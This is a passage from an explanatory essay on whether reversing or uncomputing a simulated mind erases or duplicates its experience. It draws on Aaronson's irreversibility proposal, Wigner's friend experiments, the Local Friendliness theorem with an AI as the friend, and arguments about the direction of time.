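Aaronson considered a larger version, in which advanced aliens could surround the Earth with a perfectly reflecting boundary and make it a closed quantum system. He accepted that, under his proposal, humans would then never have been conscious, even if the aliens never came. But he preferred to argue in the other direction, that since we are conscious, his proposal would be wrong if aliens could do this without taking our brains apart. He doubted that they could, because ordinary mirrors would presumably disintegrate or leak long before the information inside had recombined, and he invited readers to check this with a calculation.

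### The cosmological horizon

At the talk, someone objected that irreversible decoherence might not exist. Anti-de Sitter space is a model of space-time with a negative cosmological constant, in which light can reach the edge and return in a finite time. If the whole solar system were inside an anti-de Sitter boundary, everything in it would evolve unitarily, perhaps with only a finite number of independent states. Every record would eventually disappear as the branches of the quantum state recombined, and this would happen infinitely many times. No process inside the boundary would be strictly irreversible, so under Aaronson's proposal nobody there would ever be conscious.

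Aaronson replied that we don't seem to live in such a universe. Ours appears to have a positive cosmological constant, which makes its expansion accelerate and creates a horizon, a distance beyond which light that leaves us can never return. He speculated that records of what we do are irreversible because they are travelling towards this horizon at the speed of light. This requires no change to quantum mechanics, because the part of the universe we can interact with is an open system that loses information across its edge.

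He also asked himself whether we would all turn out to be unconscious if cosmologists found that the constant was negative, or would become negative. He answered, "No, that's stupid", and said that such a finding would mean his proposal had failed and he should look for another.

Steane notes that a superposition can become permanent before its effects reach the horizon. Once they have spread about halfway there, the expansion of the universe prevents the branches from ever recombining. Light takes billions of years to travel that far, and until then a suitably placed mirror could in principle send it back.

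If a process is irreversible when nobody ever reverses it, then whether your toothache this morning was conscious might not be settled for billions of years. If it is irreversible when nobody could reverse it, the answer depends on what counts as a possible mirror for returning the Earth's radiation. Human brains would be reversible too if a mirror only had to fit the equations of physics. To avoid this, Aaronson has to rule out mirrors that nobody could build from the matter in the actual universe, or that would overheat the Earth.

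Aaronson accepted, with a "pause to gulp bullet", that one might have to look billions of years ahead to be certain whether something met his condition. This fits his reply to wolfgang if looking ahead only reveals what was possible all along, for example by showing whether the cosmological constant stays positive. But he also told another commenter that whether decoherence "will or won't" be reversed was a question of cosmology, and on that wording, meeting the condition depends on what actually happens.

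His defence was that consciousness matters to morality and anthropic reasoning but presumably has no causal role in the fundamental laws of physics, so it could depend on the future without making those laws depend on the future. But this raises a problem about ordinary causes. Both simulated people groan at 11:56. If the pain at 11:55 depends on what the operator does at noon, it can't have caused either groan, because both groans happen before the operator acts.

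Somers thought his local condition dealt with the closed universe better. People inside the boundary would be conscious for as long as they had somewhere to put their waste heat. They would die of that heat very long before any recombination, and the recombination wouldn't change whether they had been conscious.

### Permanent records

Steane gives a more careful account of how the future might settle what happened, though he applies it to the outcomes of measurements and not to pain. Suppose that a qubit interacts with a large system of n qubits and leaves the whole in the state

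(|0⟩|00…0⟩ + e^{iα}|1⟩|11…1⟩)/√2,

where α is a phase that may be impossible to control. If one of the n qubits escapes, no measurement on the rest can distinguish this state from a simple case of chance, in which the rest is definitely in |0⟩|0…0⟩ or definitely in |1⟩|1…1⟩, with equal probability.

The escaped qubit is a permanent record if it never again has a joint effect with the rest of the system on anything, and the same is true of every further system it becomes entangled with. Every later observation will then agree with a single outcome. Steane thinks this justifies saying that one outcome happened and the other didn't, without naming a moment when the superposition collapsed.

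He compares this to the horizon of a black hole, whose exact position depends on everything that will ever fall in. Physicists don't regard general relativity as implausible or unusable for that reason. He also accepts that nobody may ever know whether a particular record is permanent. Predictions therefore carry the unstated condition that nothing in the future will undo what the observer has seen.

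The black-hole comparison shows that a respectable physical theory can contain facts about the present that depend on the future. According to general relativity, a horizon can pass through empty space because matter will collapse around that region later. Nothing there would reveal it, and someone who falls through the horizon of a large black hole notices nothing special at that moment. Physicists can let the horizon's position depend on the future partly because nothing local depends on where it is, whereas a person in pain notices the pain at the time.

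A permanent record also settles little about the sealed runs. Suppose that at 11:55 the simulated person looks at a qubit in a superposition. If the operator opens the machine at noon, the record that escapes may justify saying that the person saw 0 and not 1. But if the person is in severe pain in both parts of the superposition, the record was not needed to settle whether the pain occurred.

Steane proposes using the word "observation" only for outcomes that cannot be erased, and thinks all human experience so far has almost certainly met this standard. He doesn't conclude that a reversed experience would be unreal, but asks who could be said to have had it once it was completely reversed. He suggests that this may have happened to all of us many times, with no effect on who we are now. He is agnostic about whether a reversible process can be conscious, but says that trying to erase a conscious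 being's experience would be "deeply problematic" ethically. His question is who can be said at 12:10 to have had the experience, and it can be hard to answer even if somebody was plainly in pain at 11:55.

### Does experience depend only on the past?

The objection rests on the principle that whether someone has an experience at a given time depends only on events up to that time. Some facts about a moment do depend on what happens later. For example, whether the letter a woman is writing is her last depends on whether she writes another. But the words she puts in it don't depend on that. To reject the principle, one would have to think that whether someone is in pain can depend on later events, as whether a letter is the last one does.

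The principle needs a small adjustment because having a thought takes time. If Davenport and Olum's figure of a tenth of a second is about right, an experience that begins just before noon may depend on what happens just after noon. This could affect the last moment of the two runs, but not the pain at 11:55.

*Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* offers a way to say when an event is over that doesn't wait for anyone to look.

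According to this 2026 paper, an experiment under ordinary conditions is finished long before a conscious experimenter sees the result, provided one can consistently imagine that an observer had already witnessed it. For example, if a computer timestamps a rare particle track at 7:43:52 a.m., the track appeared then, not when someone read the file.

The same test applies to the sealed runs. In Davenport and Olum's boxes, a witness who saw whether the computer was running would destroy the interference pattern, so one can't consistently imagine a witness there. But the operator started both of the 11:50 runs, and if the simulation itself involves no superposition, a witness could copy its state at 11:55 without disturbing it or preventing the reversal. By this test, what had happened in either machine by 11:55 was already settled at that time.

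Some researchers don't make irreversibility a condition for experience. *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer* (2026) describes conscious access in a closed quantum system in terms of correlations between its parts. It suggests that humans may never be able to imagine the resulting experience, since ours seems to be organised around stable, knowable states. Such an account doesn't require information to escape the system, so it gives no reason to treat the two machines differently before noon.

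If the principle is right, either both runs contained pain at 11:55 or neither did. Anyone who believes that the opened run hurt must then accept that the reversed run hurt too. Someone can hold the no-experience claim only by accepting that neither run hurt, and that the person who comes out of the opened machine at noon, still shaking, remembers pain that nobody felt.

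## What quantum mechanics says about an observer who is reversed

An experience at 11:55 should not depend on what the operator does at noon. This principle is harder to keep if the simulated person looks at a qubit in a superposition and the operator then reverses the simulation. Quantum mechanics predicts results for such an experiment that conflict with a similar principle, unless there is no single fact about what the person saw.

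### Wigner's friend

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner asked what happens when someone else makes a measurement in a sealed laboratory. Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. An isolated system evolves unitarily, but a measurement makes the state collapse to the one that matches the result. Suppose Wigner's friend measures a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. By the collapse rule, she sees either 0 or 1, and the qubit is then in that state. Wigner, who is outside, can treat the whole laboratory as an isolated system. By the unitary rule, its state is

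(|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√2,

which contains no definite result.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) explain in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* that with enough control over the laboratory, Wigner could test whether it is in this superposition, much as agent B tests agent A in Aaronson's version.

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, quote the passage in which Wigner called the superposition absurd because it seemed to imply that his friend was "in a state of suspended animation" until Wigner asked what the friend had seen. He concluded that the equations of quantum mechanics must stop being linear when a conscious being is involved. If he was right, nobody could uncompute a conscious observer who had looked at such a qubit.

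### The note that survives the reversal

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch described a version in which the friend, Professor X, is a machine that thinks as well as a human being and leaves a note. The professor measures the qubit and writes that he now knows whether it is 0 or 1 and has only one of these values in mind, but he doesn't write which. The experimenter then reverses the measurement but leaves the note, which still shows that the measurement took place. The reversal works because the note is the same for both results, like the friend's record in Zurek's example.

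Afterwards the professor can read that he once knew one definite value, but an interference measurement on the qubit shows that both values were present. As Wiseman and colleagues recount, Deutsch inferred that more than one copy of the professor had existed and that the copies had merged. He thought that only the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs in some branch of the quantum state, could explain this.

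Wiseman and colleagues think the note proves little. If the professor really composed it while thinking of 0, it would probably differ slightly from one he composed while thinking of 1, perhaps by a comma or the exact position of the ink. Any such difference would be a trace of the result and would spoil the reversal. He would therefore have to choose the exact message in advance and then, in effect, press a button to print it, so the message would be no evidence of what he was thinking.

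This objection is weaker for a very short message. Suppose the experimenter asks, "Have you seen exactly one result?" and the machine copies out a single bit of the reply at a fixed step, as in the "Does it hurt?" example. The professor can think about the question and would answer no if he had seen nothing, so the bit depends on his thoughts. Wiseman and colleagues consider a similar device, a second quantum computer that checks whether the professor has either value in mind without distinguishing between them. They find it more convincing than a printed message, but point out that we could trust it only if we already accepted the quantum description of the experiment.

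Even a sincere yes would not show that there was one definite result. Unitary evolution is linear, so a machine that answers yes after measuring 0 and yes after measuring 1 must also answer yes when the qubit is in a superposition of the two. It would give the same answer if one result had occurred, if both had, or if there was no fact about which had. The note also would not show that the professor had experienced anything, since a program with no inner life would write the same words if it carried out the same steps. But the note and the interference together would show that making and recording an observation had not collapsed the state. This would refute Wigner's proposal if the professor was conscious.

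### Do conscious observers "unthink"?

In 2000 the physicist Karl Svozil asked, in *Quantum interfaces*, what the reversal would do to a conscious mind. He pointed out that restoring the qubit requires restoring the observer too, so no knowledge of the result can remain in the observer's brain. He added that the observer would not even know that a measurement had taken place, but the reversal need not erase that much, because a note like Professor X's can survive. Svozil found it hard to accept that, if consciousness is separate from the brain, observers would simply "unthink" what they have seen. The mind might "carry away" a result that the brain has lost.

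He proposed a test of this idea:

1. An observer measures a qubit whose result is random and becomes aware of the result.
2. Someone reverses the measurement, including its effects on the observer's brain.
3. The observer predicts the result of a second measurement, using whatever the mind has kept.
4. Someone repeats the measurement and compares the result with the prediction.

According to Svozil, a wrong prediction would falsify the hypothesis that consciousness exists beyond matter. But quantum mechanics gives no reason to expect the second result to match the first. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, an observer who predicted the second result from a perfect immaterial memory of the first would still be wrong half the time. And if the observer remembers nothing after the reversal, they may still have been aware of the first result before it.

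Svozil compares the dualist's idea to playing a virtual reality game. The software can undo an event in the game, but the player still remembers it, because the player's memory is outside the game. A simulated person whose whole mind is in the machine has no such outside memory.

### Asking the friend or reversing him

Bong and colleagues turned Wigner's puzzle into a theorem that experiments can test. Their version has two friends, but one is enough. A source prepares two qubits in the entangled state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. It sends one to Charlie, who is in a sealed laboratory, and the other to Bob, who is far away. Charlie measures his qubit and gets a result c, which we can call +1 or −1. Alice, who controls the laboratory, then chooses at random between two settings:

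- With setting 1, she opens the laboratory, asks Charlie what he saw and records his answer as her own result.
- With setting 2, she reverses Charlie's measurement, including his memory of it, and measures the qubit herself in a different way.

Bob also chooses at random between two ways of measuring his qubit. They repeat the experiment many times and compare their results.

Bong and colleagues make three assumptions, which they call Local Friendliness:

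- **Absoluteness of observed events.** An observed result is a single real event, and not a fact only relative to some person or branch. So c has one value in every run, even when Alice later erases all record of it.
- **No superdeterminism.** Alice's and Bob's free choices are not correlated with anything that happened earlier, including c.
- **Locality.** Alice's choice of setting does not change the probabilities of Bob's results, and Bob's choice does not change the probabilities of hers.

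Later papers combine the second and third assumptions into one called Local Agency, which allows a free choice to be correlated only with events in its future. This assumption implies that what Charlie saw cannot depend on whether Alice later reverses him. This is closely related to the principle that pain at 11:55 cannot depend on the operator's choice at noon.

Let ⟨A₁B₂⟩ be the average product of Alice's and Bob's results when she uses setting 1 and he uses setting 2, and similarly for the other pairs. The assumptions imply that

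S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0.

To see why, let b₁ and b₂ be Bob's average results for his two settings in the runs where Charlie saw a particular result c, and let a₂ be Alice's average result in those runs when she reverses Charlie. By locality, none of these averages depends on the other person's setting. When Alice asks Charlie, her result is always c, so the first two terms add up to c(b₂ − b₁), which is at most |b₂ − b₁|.

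For the other two terms, we use the fact that ab = |a + b| − 1 when a and b are each +1 or −1. So −⟨A₂B₁⟩ is at most 1 − |a₂ + b₁|, and −⟨A₂B₂⟩ is at most 1 − |a₂ + b₂|. Their sum is at most 2 − |b₂ − b₁|, so all four terms together are at most 2. The same limit holds for the other value of c. Since the settings are independent of c, it also holds for all the runs taken together.

Quantum mechanics allows S to reach 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. With the best choice of measurements, each of the four terms equals 1/√2, so they add up to 2√2.

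The proof requires that c have a value even in the runs where Alice reverses Charlie and no record of c survives. If S is greater than 0 and Charlie is a genuine observer, at least one assumption is false. Either there is no single fact about what Charlie saw, or free choices can be correlated with events outside their future.

With two settings each, this inequality has the same form as one from the physicist John Bell's theorem about entangled particles. But Bell needed a further assumption, for example that the results of all possible measurements are determined in advance. Violating the inequality with a genuine friend would therefore have stronger implications than violating it in an ordinary Bell experiment.

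Bong and colleagues violated inequalities of this kind in an experiment, but the "friend" in it was the path of a single photon, which "observed" the photon's polarisation. They called the experiment a proof of principle.

### An AI as the friend

Because nobody can reverse a human being, Wiseman and colleagues propose using a human-level AI on a quantum computer, which they call Quall-E. Their theorem replaces the assumption about observed events with three assumptions about thoughts. The first is that thoughts depend on physical events in a limited region of space and time. The second is that one's own communicable thoughts are absolutely real, rather than real only relative to something else. The third is that if another system shows cognitive ability at least equal to one's own, the thoughts it communicates are as real as one's own. The theorem also assumes Local Agency, that a digital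 computer can run a human-level AI, and that very large, fast quantum computers are possible. They argue that these six assumptions cannot all be true.

People would first talk to Quall-E for long enough to be convinced of its abilities. During these conversations it would run normally, without any large-scale entanglement. In the experiment, Quall-E would look at a qubit, think about the result for about a second and send Alice a message. Alice could either read it or reverse Quall-E by sending the message back unread and having the machine undo the last second. Bob would have to be about a light-second away, most of the distance to the Moon.

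Wiseman and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits. With near-term gate speeds and today's methods, one second of human-speed thought would take almost 600 years. They describe advances that together might eliminate this slowdown of about 10¹⁰ times. An imperfect reversal could still produce a violation, since the photon experiment violated one of the inequalities even with roughly 20 per cent noise. A violation would therefore not prove that the reversal had left no trace.

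Wiseman and colleagues also consider whether Quall-E might object to losing a second of its life, fear that the reversal would be unpleasant, or worry that the Quall-E who made the observation would be destroyed and a new one created. They think it would be "grossly immoral" to ignore such concerns, because the experiment depends on treating Quall-E as the cognitive equal of a human. They would require its consent and the approval of an ethics committee, and perhaps let it stop Alice from reversing it in any run. They expect people will already have agreed on rules for reversing AIs and wiping their memories on ordinary computers.

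The option to withdraw could interfere with the experiment. If Quall-E would withdraw after seeing 0 but not after seeing 1, then not withdrawing would reveal that it had seen 1, and the superposition would be lost. Its decision would therefore have to be independent of the result. Asking Quall-E afterwards would not reveal whether the reversal was unpleasant, because it would have only the memories it had before the observation.

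### One friend, then two, then one

Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, argues that the six assumptions do not yet produce a contradiction, because they don't rule out one friend before the observation, two after it, and one again at the end. Kent compares this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which a scanner makes a perfect copy of a person, and both people then remember the same earlier life.

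Suppose every run has one Charlie who sees +1 and another who sees −1. When Alice asks what Charlie saw, she learns only which of them she is talking to. There was no single earlier result c that hers must match, so the proof of the inequality fails. Local Agency still rules out faster-than-light signals, but quantum mechanics doesn't allow those anyway.

Unlike the many-worlds interpretation, this involves only one world, and Alice is never duplicated. Kent thinks it could fit some collapse theories, which describe the world in terms of the density of matter in space. In such a theory, there might be two overlapping friends during the experiment, each with half the normal density. Kent sees no obvious reason why halving someone's density should change their experience.

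These theories also leave behind extremely faint versions of results that did not occur, which is a problem because we don't want to count those versions as people. Kent suggests that they disappear into the background of other microscopic contributions, so that it is no longer natural to describe any part of that background as a separate person. To rule out duplicate friends, he says, the theorem must also assume that a conscious person has at most one conscious successor at any later time and at most one predecessor at any earlier time.

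If the friend was in pain throughout the experiment, duplication would affect the amount of suffering, because one person would be in pain before the observation and two people would be in pain between the observation and the reversal.

Kent also objects that Wiseman and colleagues write "thoughts" instead of "conscious thoughts". They avoid the word "consciousness" because people disagree about what it means, but they defend the reality of their own thoughts by appealing to Descartes. Kent replies that Descartes's argument supports only conscious thoughts. We also have unconscious thoughts that affect what we say and do, and an AI could equal us in cognitive ability while having only unconscious ones. Quall-E could therefore qualify as a friend under the theorem without being able to suffer.

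The assumption that thoughts depend on events in a limited region might also be false. Brain activity disturbs the electromagnetic and gravitational fields around it, and some of these disturbances travel away forever. Kent notes that the evidence linking minds to brains may be equally compatible with experience depending on these fields, or only on the part that escapes. He doesn't endorse this view, but thinks the theorem should acknowledge the possibility. If experience depended only on the part that escapes, a perfectly isolated friend would have no experience, as Aaronson's proposal also implies. Kent concludes that the experiment cannot be truly persuasive until we have a theory of consciousness based on evidence.

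### Small agents on a quantum chip

Experiments have begun to use more complicated friends than a photon's path. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, reported the first violations with friends larger than a single photonic qubit. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, gave their friends simple abilities instead of concentrating on size. They ran three agents on an IBM quantum processor:

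- The Reflex Agent uses a CNOT gate to copy its result into a memory qubit, and switches on another qubit if the result is 1.
- The Guessing Agent records its result and predicts what a second measurement will give after a known rotation of the qubit. In theory it should be right 75 per cent of the time, and on the IBM chip it was right 71.5 per cent of the time.
- The Betting Agent always bets that the second result will be 1. It stakes 1/4 if the first result was 0 and 3/4 if it was 1, which are the probabilities of winning in each case.

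For comparison, a fourth circuit always stakes 3/4. When Alice chooses to reverse the agent, the machine undoes everything the agent has done since the observation, including any guess or bet.

On real hardware, Alice's reading of the agent's memory is sometimes wrong. If this happens with probability at most ε, the limit on S rises from 0 to 4ε. Laux and Cavalcanti estimated ε at about 2 per cent in separate calibration runs.

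| Agent | Measured S | Estimated limit, 4ε |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0.465 ± 0.009 | 0.070 |
| Guessing | 0.435 ± 0.013 | 0.094 |
| Always stakes 3/4 | 0.378 ± 0.019 | 0.078 |
| Betting | 0.306 ± 0.012 | 0.068 |

All four values are well above the estimated limits, though the calibration doesn't strictly rule out larger errors. But they are well below the ideal 0.83, and S is lowest for the Betting Agent, which has the largest circuit. Ordinary noise can explain this, but Laux and Cavalcanti note that the data don't exclude an additional effect of the agent's complexity.

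The experiment also leaves two loopholes open. Alice's and Bob's qubits were on the same chip, but would need to be about 1.8 km apart to rule out influences at the speed of light. The random settings also came from that chip, so they may not have been independent of the results. The experiment shows that a machine can reverse a record and the actions based on it well enough to violate the inequality. But the agents have only one or two qubits of memory and follow fixed rules, so the experiment gives no reason to think that anyone's experience was reversed.

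### What the friend saw, according to different theories

If a full experiment with Quall-E violated the inequality, physicists would still disagree about what happened before the reversal. Wiseman and colleagues compare several theories by the assumption each rejects.

| Theory | What Quall-E saw before the reversal | Rejected assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds | each result, in a different branch | thoughts are absolutely real |
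| Relational quantum mechanics | one result, relative to Quall-E | thoughts are absolutely real |
| Hidden variables | one definite result | Local Agency |
| Spontaneous collapse | no definite result | an AI's thoughts are as real as ours |
| Thinking causes collapse | one definite result, which nobody can reverse | large quantum computers are possible |

In a many-worlds theory, the reversal brings the two branches back together, as Deutsch described. In relational quantum mechanics, developed by Carlo Rovelli, physical facts hold only relative to particular systems. A result can exist relative to Quall-E but not relative to Alice, and after the reversal no system has a record of it. Bohmian mechanics, the best-known hidden-variable theory, adds variables that always have definite values. In that theory, Quall-E would have seen one particular result, but choices made far away could influence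 what happens in the laboratory.

Spontaneous collapse theories add random collapses to quantum mechanics, which keep human-scale objects from remaining in superpositions. A quantum computer can correct these collapses like any other errors, so Quall-E could stay in a superposition. Wiseman and colleagues conclude that nothing in its physical state would then correspond to one thought instead of the other. Kent interprets the same kind of theory differently, as describing two half-density friends, and on that interpretation both thoughts occur.

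The philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have proposed a model in which consciousness causes collapse. If Quall-E is conscious, the model does not allow it to be in a superposition of two different thoughts, so the reversal would fail. Unlike the other theories in the table, this one predicts that the experiment would not violate the inequality.

These differences matter if the qubit determines whether anyone suffers. Suppose the simulation can produce experience, and the simulated person is in pain if the qubit is 1 and comfortable if it is 0. According to many-worlds, someone is in pain in one branch until the reversal. According to Bohmian mechanics, the person either was or wasn't in pain, and nobody can ever find out which. On Wiseman and colleagues' reading of collapse theories, there is no fact about whether the person was in pain.

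The run controlled by an isolated qubit is a similar case, and so are Davenport and Olum's computers in a double-slit experiment. Quantum mechanics alone doesn't require Bennett's view that information about which alternative occurred never existed. In a many-worlds theory, the simulation did run in one branch.

### A run with no superposition

The original ten-minute simulation raises none of these problems. It involves no superposition, so its memory holds one definite string of bits at every step, whether it runs forward or backward. If the machine uses quantum error correction, its physical qubits may be entangled, but the bits they encode are still definite.

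Wigner's puzzle arose because he and his friend described the laboratory differently. Here, an operator who knows s₀ and the program would assign the memory exactly the state it is in, so a witness could copy that state at 11:55 without preventing the reversal.

The simulated person could look at a qubit during the run without creating a conflict as long as the qubit was definitely 0 or definitely 1, because there would be only one result to see. Such a qubit can't be entangled with Bob's, so quantum mechanics predicts that S will not exceed 0.

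The Local Friendliness theorem therefore does not support the claim that a reversed run contains no experience. It concerns whether there is a single absolute fact about which of several possible results an observer saw. Even where the theorem applies, the lack of such a fact does not have to mean that nothing happened. In the many-worlds interpretation, for example, each possible result is observed. In the ten-minute run, the states that make up the simulated person's pain occur one after another, and reversing the run later gives no quantum-mechanical reason to doubt that they occurred.

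## Whether the backward run is an experience, and how many to count

If the forward run caused suffering, an operator at minute ten has to decide whether to start a backward run that may cause suffering too. Aaronson raised the problem with a quantum computer that simulates your brain by applying a transformation U, then applies U⁻¹ to clear away the leftover data. He asked whether, during U⁻¹, you would have the same thoughts and feelings a second time, different ones because everything happens in reverse, or none in either half because U⁻¹U is "just a convoluted implementation of the identity function".

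### The identity argument

The argument that nobody suffers starts from the fact that applying U and then U⁻¹ amounts to applying I, the transformation that changes nothing. A machine that stands idle for twenty minutes also applies I. Nobody suffers in the idle machine, so by this argument nobody suffers in the machine that runs U and then U⁻¹.

The identity operation I describes only the overall effect of a process, meaning which final state it produces from each starting state. Very different processes can have the same overall effect. A machine that adds 3 to a number and then subtracts 3 leaves the number unchanged, and so does a machine that never touches it. But if the number starts at 10, only the first machine ever holds 13. Similarly, at minute ten, the simulating machine is in state s_N and contains a person who remembers ten minutes of pain, while the idle machine is still in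 s₀.

Functionalists also have reason to care about the steps between input and output. Aaronson describes an imaginary lookup table, much larger than the observable universe, that lists your brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. If only the relation between inputs and outputs mattered, the table would be as conscious as you are.

The identity argument also gives odd results when the run changes slightly. Suppose the operator copies out one answer bit at minute ten. The full twenty minutes no longer amount to I, because the answer bit may have changed. It would be strange if copying that bit determined whether the ten minutes already past contained agony. Or suppose the machine runs the simulation forward, then backward, then forward again. The overall effect is U, the same as for a single forward run. If only the overall effect matters, there was one experience, but the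 machine made two identical forward passes and there is no basis for saying which one produced it.

A program optimizer might detect that U⁻¹U has no net effect and delete both halves. Nobody would then suffer, because the machine would never enter the painful states. But being able to delete the halves doesn't make running them harmless. The claim that running them produces no experience needs a further premise about consciousness, such as Aaronson's requirement of irreversibility.

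### Corbin's argument and Finney's reply

Corbin argued in 2001 that the backward run feels the same as the forward run. All the functionalists he knew agreed that a Turing machine would be conscious if it ran the right program, perhaps only if it was also in the right situation and could respond to a range of inputs. He wrote that uncomputing is exactly what would happen if the arrow of time were reversed, but that the two directions of time are symmetrical, so there is "no place to stand and claim" that time is going one way and not the other. Un-experiencing something would therefore be "just as fun as experiencing it", and by the same reasoning, un-experiencing a pain would hurt as much as experiencing it.

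Finney replied the same day with the example of a Brownian computer, which drifts back and forth through its computation. If every step produces a little consciousness, the simulated person thinks thought 1, then thought 2, then thought 2 backwards, then thought 2 forwards again, and so on. Afterwards the person remembers only 1, 2, 3. Finney wrote that we have evidence only that the computation took place and finished. He also asked what it feels like to have memories erased instead of stored, and saw no way to find out by asking. Someone who answers after a step has been reversed will give the same answer as if the step had never occurred.

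Aaronson tells a similar story, which he heard from the physicist John Preskill. People in the far future ask an intelligent quantum computer whether it felt itself branch into many copies while it was factoring a large number. It thinks for a while and replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember.

Interrupting the backward run would not help either. Suppose the operator stops it at the state for minute five, switches to the forward program and asks the simulated person what is happening. The person has the same memories as at minute five of the original run, so they will give the same reply they would have given then.

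Garret (2014), in *Parallel universes and the arrow of time*, asks what it would feel like to make a measurement in a sealed chamber and then have everything in the chamber reversed, including the measurement and your brain. He answers that it would feel exactly as if nothing had happened. You would discover the reversal only on coming out, when you found that more time had passed outside than you had experienced. This answer describes your state of mind after the reversal, when your brain has returned to its earlier state. The patient who groaned under midazolam also wakes up feeling as if nothing had happened. Garret's answer leaves open what you felt during the reversal, which you could not learn from memory.

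Finney's example needs correcting because it assumes that a Brownian computer is as likely to step backward as forward. If it instead takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back, like the enzyme in Bennett's calculation, the chance that it ever slips back k steps from its present position is (10/11)ᵏ. For 1,000 steps, that is less than one in 10⁴¹, and a simulated thought would take far more steps. The machine would keep repeating tiny fragments of thoughts, but would almost never run a whole thought backward.

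### Time's direction and backward brains

Corbin's argument rests on two assumptions. The first, which he states, is that neither direction of time is special. The second, which he doesn't state, is that a person's experience depends only on what happens inside the machine. He needs the second because clocks outside the machine keep moving forward during the backward run. If the whole universe ran in reverse, everything would keep the same relations to everything else, and one could argue that nothing had really changed. Reversing a single computer does change its relation to the clocks outside. Someone inside the machine plausibly wouldn't feel this change, but the symmetry of time doesn't prove that.

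Philosophers disagree about whether time has a direction of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Arrow of Time* describes one camp that considers the arrow intrinsic to time and another that thinks it is, or results from, the many physical processes that regularly go only one way. In *The Flow of Time*, Price (2009) calls the idea of an objective direction "doubtfully coherent".

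Mazzola's *Where Does Time Go?* (2012) reconstructs an earlier argument by Price. To say that the hands of a clock turn clockwise, we must already have decided which direction of time counts as positive, and by convention we choose the one towards the future. If we then define the future as the direction in which time flows, the definition is circular. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that the Mississippi plainly flows from north to south, and that this fact requires a real difference between the future and past directions.

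Mazzola thinks this reply fails, because Price can say that the river's direction depends on observers too. But he also objects that if everything that flows must flow in some direction, and no direction is objective, then not even rivers objectively flow. If some things can flow without an objective direction, time might be one of them, and Price's argument no longer shows that time doesn't flow.

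The same disagreement extends to what Price calls "backward brains". He contrasts Maudlin with Ludwig Boltzmann, who held that the two directions of time are indistinguishable for the universe as a whole. Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and the Psychological Arrow of Time*, quote Boltzmann's comparison with gravity. Just as people on Earth call the direction towards the planet's centre "down", living beings anywhere would call the direction towards the less probable, lower-entropy state "the past".

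Suppose that in some distant region entropy falls as our clocks advance. On Boltzmann's view, a person there lives an ordinary life, with their past in the direction we call the future. But if time has an intrinsic direction, that person's brain really runs backwards. Their memories exist before the events they record, and light travels out of their eyes. Someone who believes in an intrinsic direction can reasonably doubt that such a process is an experience, because all the brains we have evidence about run the other way.

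A computer's backward run differs from both descriptions. In Boltzmann's region, heat would flow back into the machine from the room. A real processor draws power and warms the room whether it runs forward or backward, and each state in the backward run produces the next by ordinary physics. The backward run reverses only the order of the memory contents. Corbin's claim that uncomputing is exactly what a reversal of time would produce therefore holds only for an ideal machine that gives off no heat.

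Hemmo and Shenker doubt that entropy explains why time seems to have a direction. The inner ear senses gravity, but we know of no organ that senses entropy, and some processes in the brain may lower entropy while others raise it. They suggest that the feeling comes from some asymmetry in the same parts of the brain that produce the experience. Ideally, a scientist who examined a brain at a single moment could tell which direction in time felt like the past. For example, the brain keeps memories and expectations in different regions, so an event might feel past because of where the brain stores it.

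If that is right, a simulated person who feels anything during the backward run would feel time moving forward as usual, because the state for minute six contains memories of minute five and none of minute seven, whichever way the machine is running. Davenport and Olum reach a similar conclusion about their reversed computers, which have to "unthink" their thoughts by stepping back through the same states. They write that if the first half of the process is an observer, one could consider the second half a time-reversed observer. A brain of this kind would then have a 50 per cent chance of being wrong about the direction of time. That figure depends on counting the second half, which is the point in dispute.

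### What the pain depends on

Suppose first that experience depends only on momentary states. Then the backward run hurts as much as the forward run, and in the same way. At minute fourteen by the wall clock, the simulated person is back in the state for minute six. They remember minute five and dread minute seven, although the machine has already run back through minute seven and won't return to it. If the pain was getting worse at minute six of the forward run, it seems to them to be getting worse now, although an outside observer would see it fading.

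Even the recorded velocities are the same in the backward run as in the forward run. If the memory records a simulated hand's velocity as 5 cm per second to the right, that value isn't reversed in the backward run, though each new state puts the hand further left. If someone reversed a biological brain molecule by molecule, the molecules would have opposite velocities. A simulated person's states during the backward run are therefore closer to the original ones than a reversed human's would be.

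The weakness of this view is that a stored checkpoint contains the same bits. If the bits alone were enough, keeping a checkpoint of the worst moment on a disk for a year would produce a year of agony. Aaronson similarly asks why anyone has to consult the lookup table if it can produce consciousness. Most people would say the machine has to be doing something. In that case the momentary state isn't enough, and what the machine does next may matter.

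*Are mental states nonlocal?* (2020) defends momentary mental states by arguing that states extended in time would be "nonlocal in time" and would conflict with the description of the physical world as a dynamical system. This is not a strong objection to extended states, since a storm lasts for hours even though the weather at each moment leads to the weather at the next. *Passage Flow and the Logic of Temporal Perspectives* argues that the brain integrates information over time, rather than replacing one image with another like a video screen. This could help the momentary view, because a single brain state could contain a summary of the last second, including the sense that something is changing.

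Another possibility is that experience requires a series of states in the right order. If this means only that each state must have the right neighbours, the backward run qualifies. If the direction matters too, the backward run is a different sequence, just as a tune played backwards is a different tune. How much the experience changes would depend on its content. A steady ache would perhaps feel the same in either direction, but fear followed by relief would not. The backward run might produce an experience that no human has ever had, or no experience at all.

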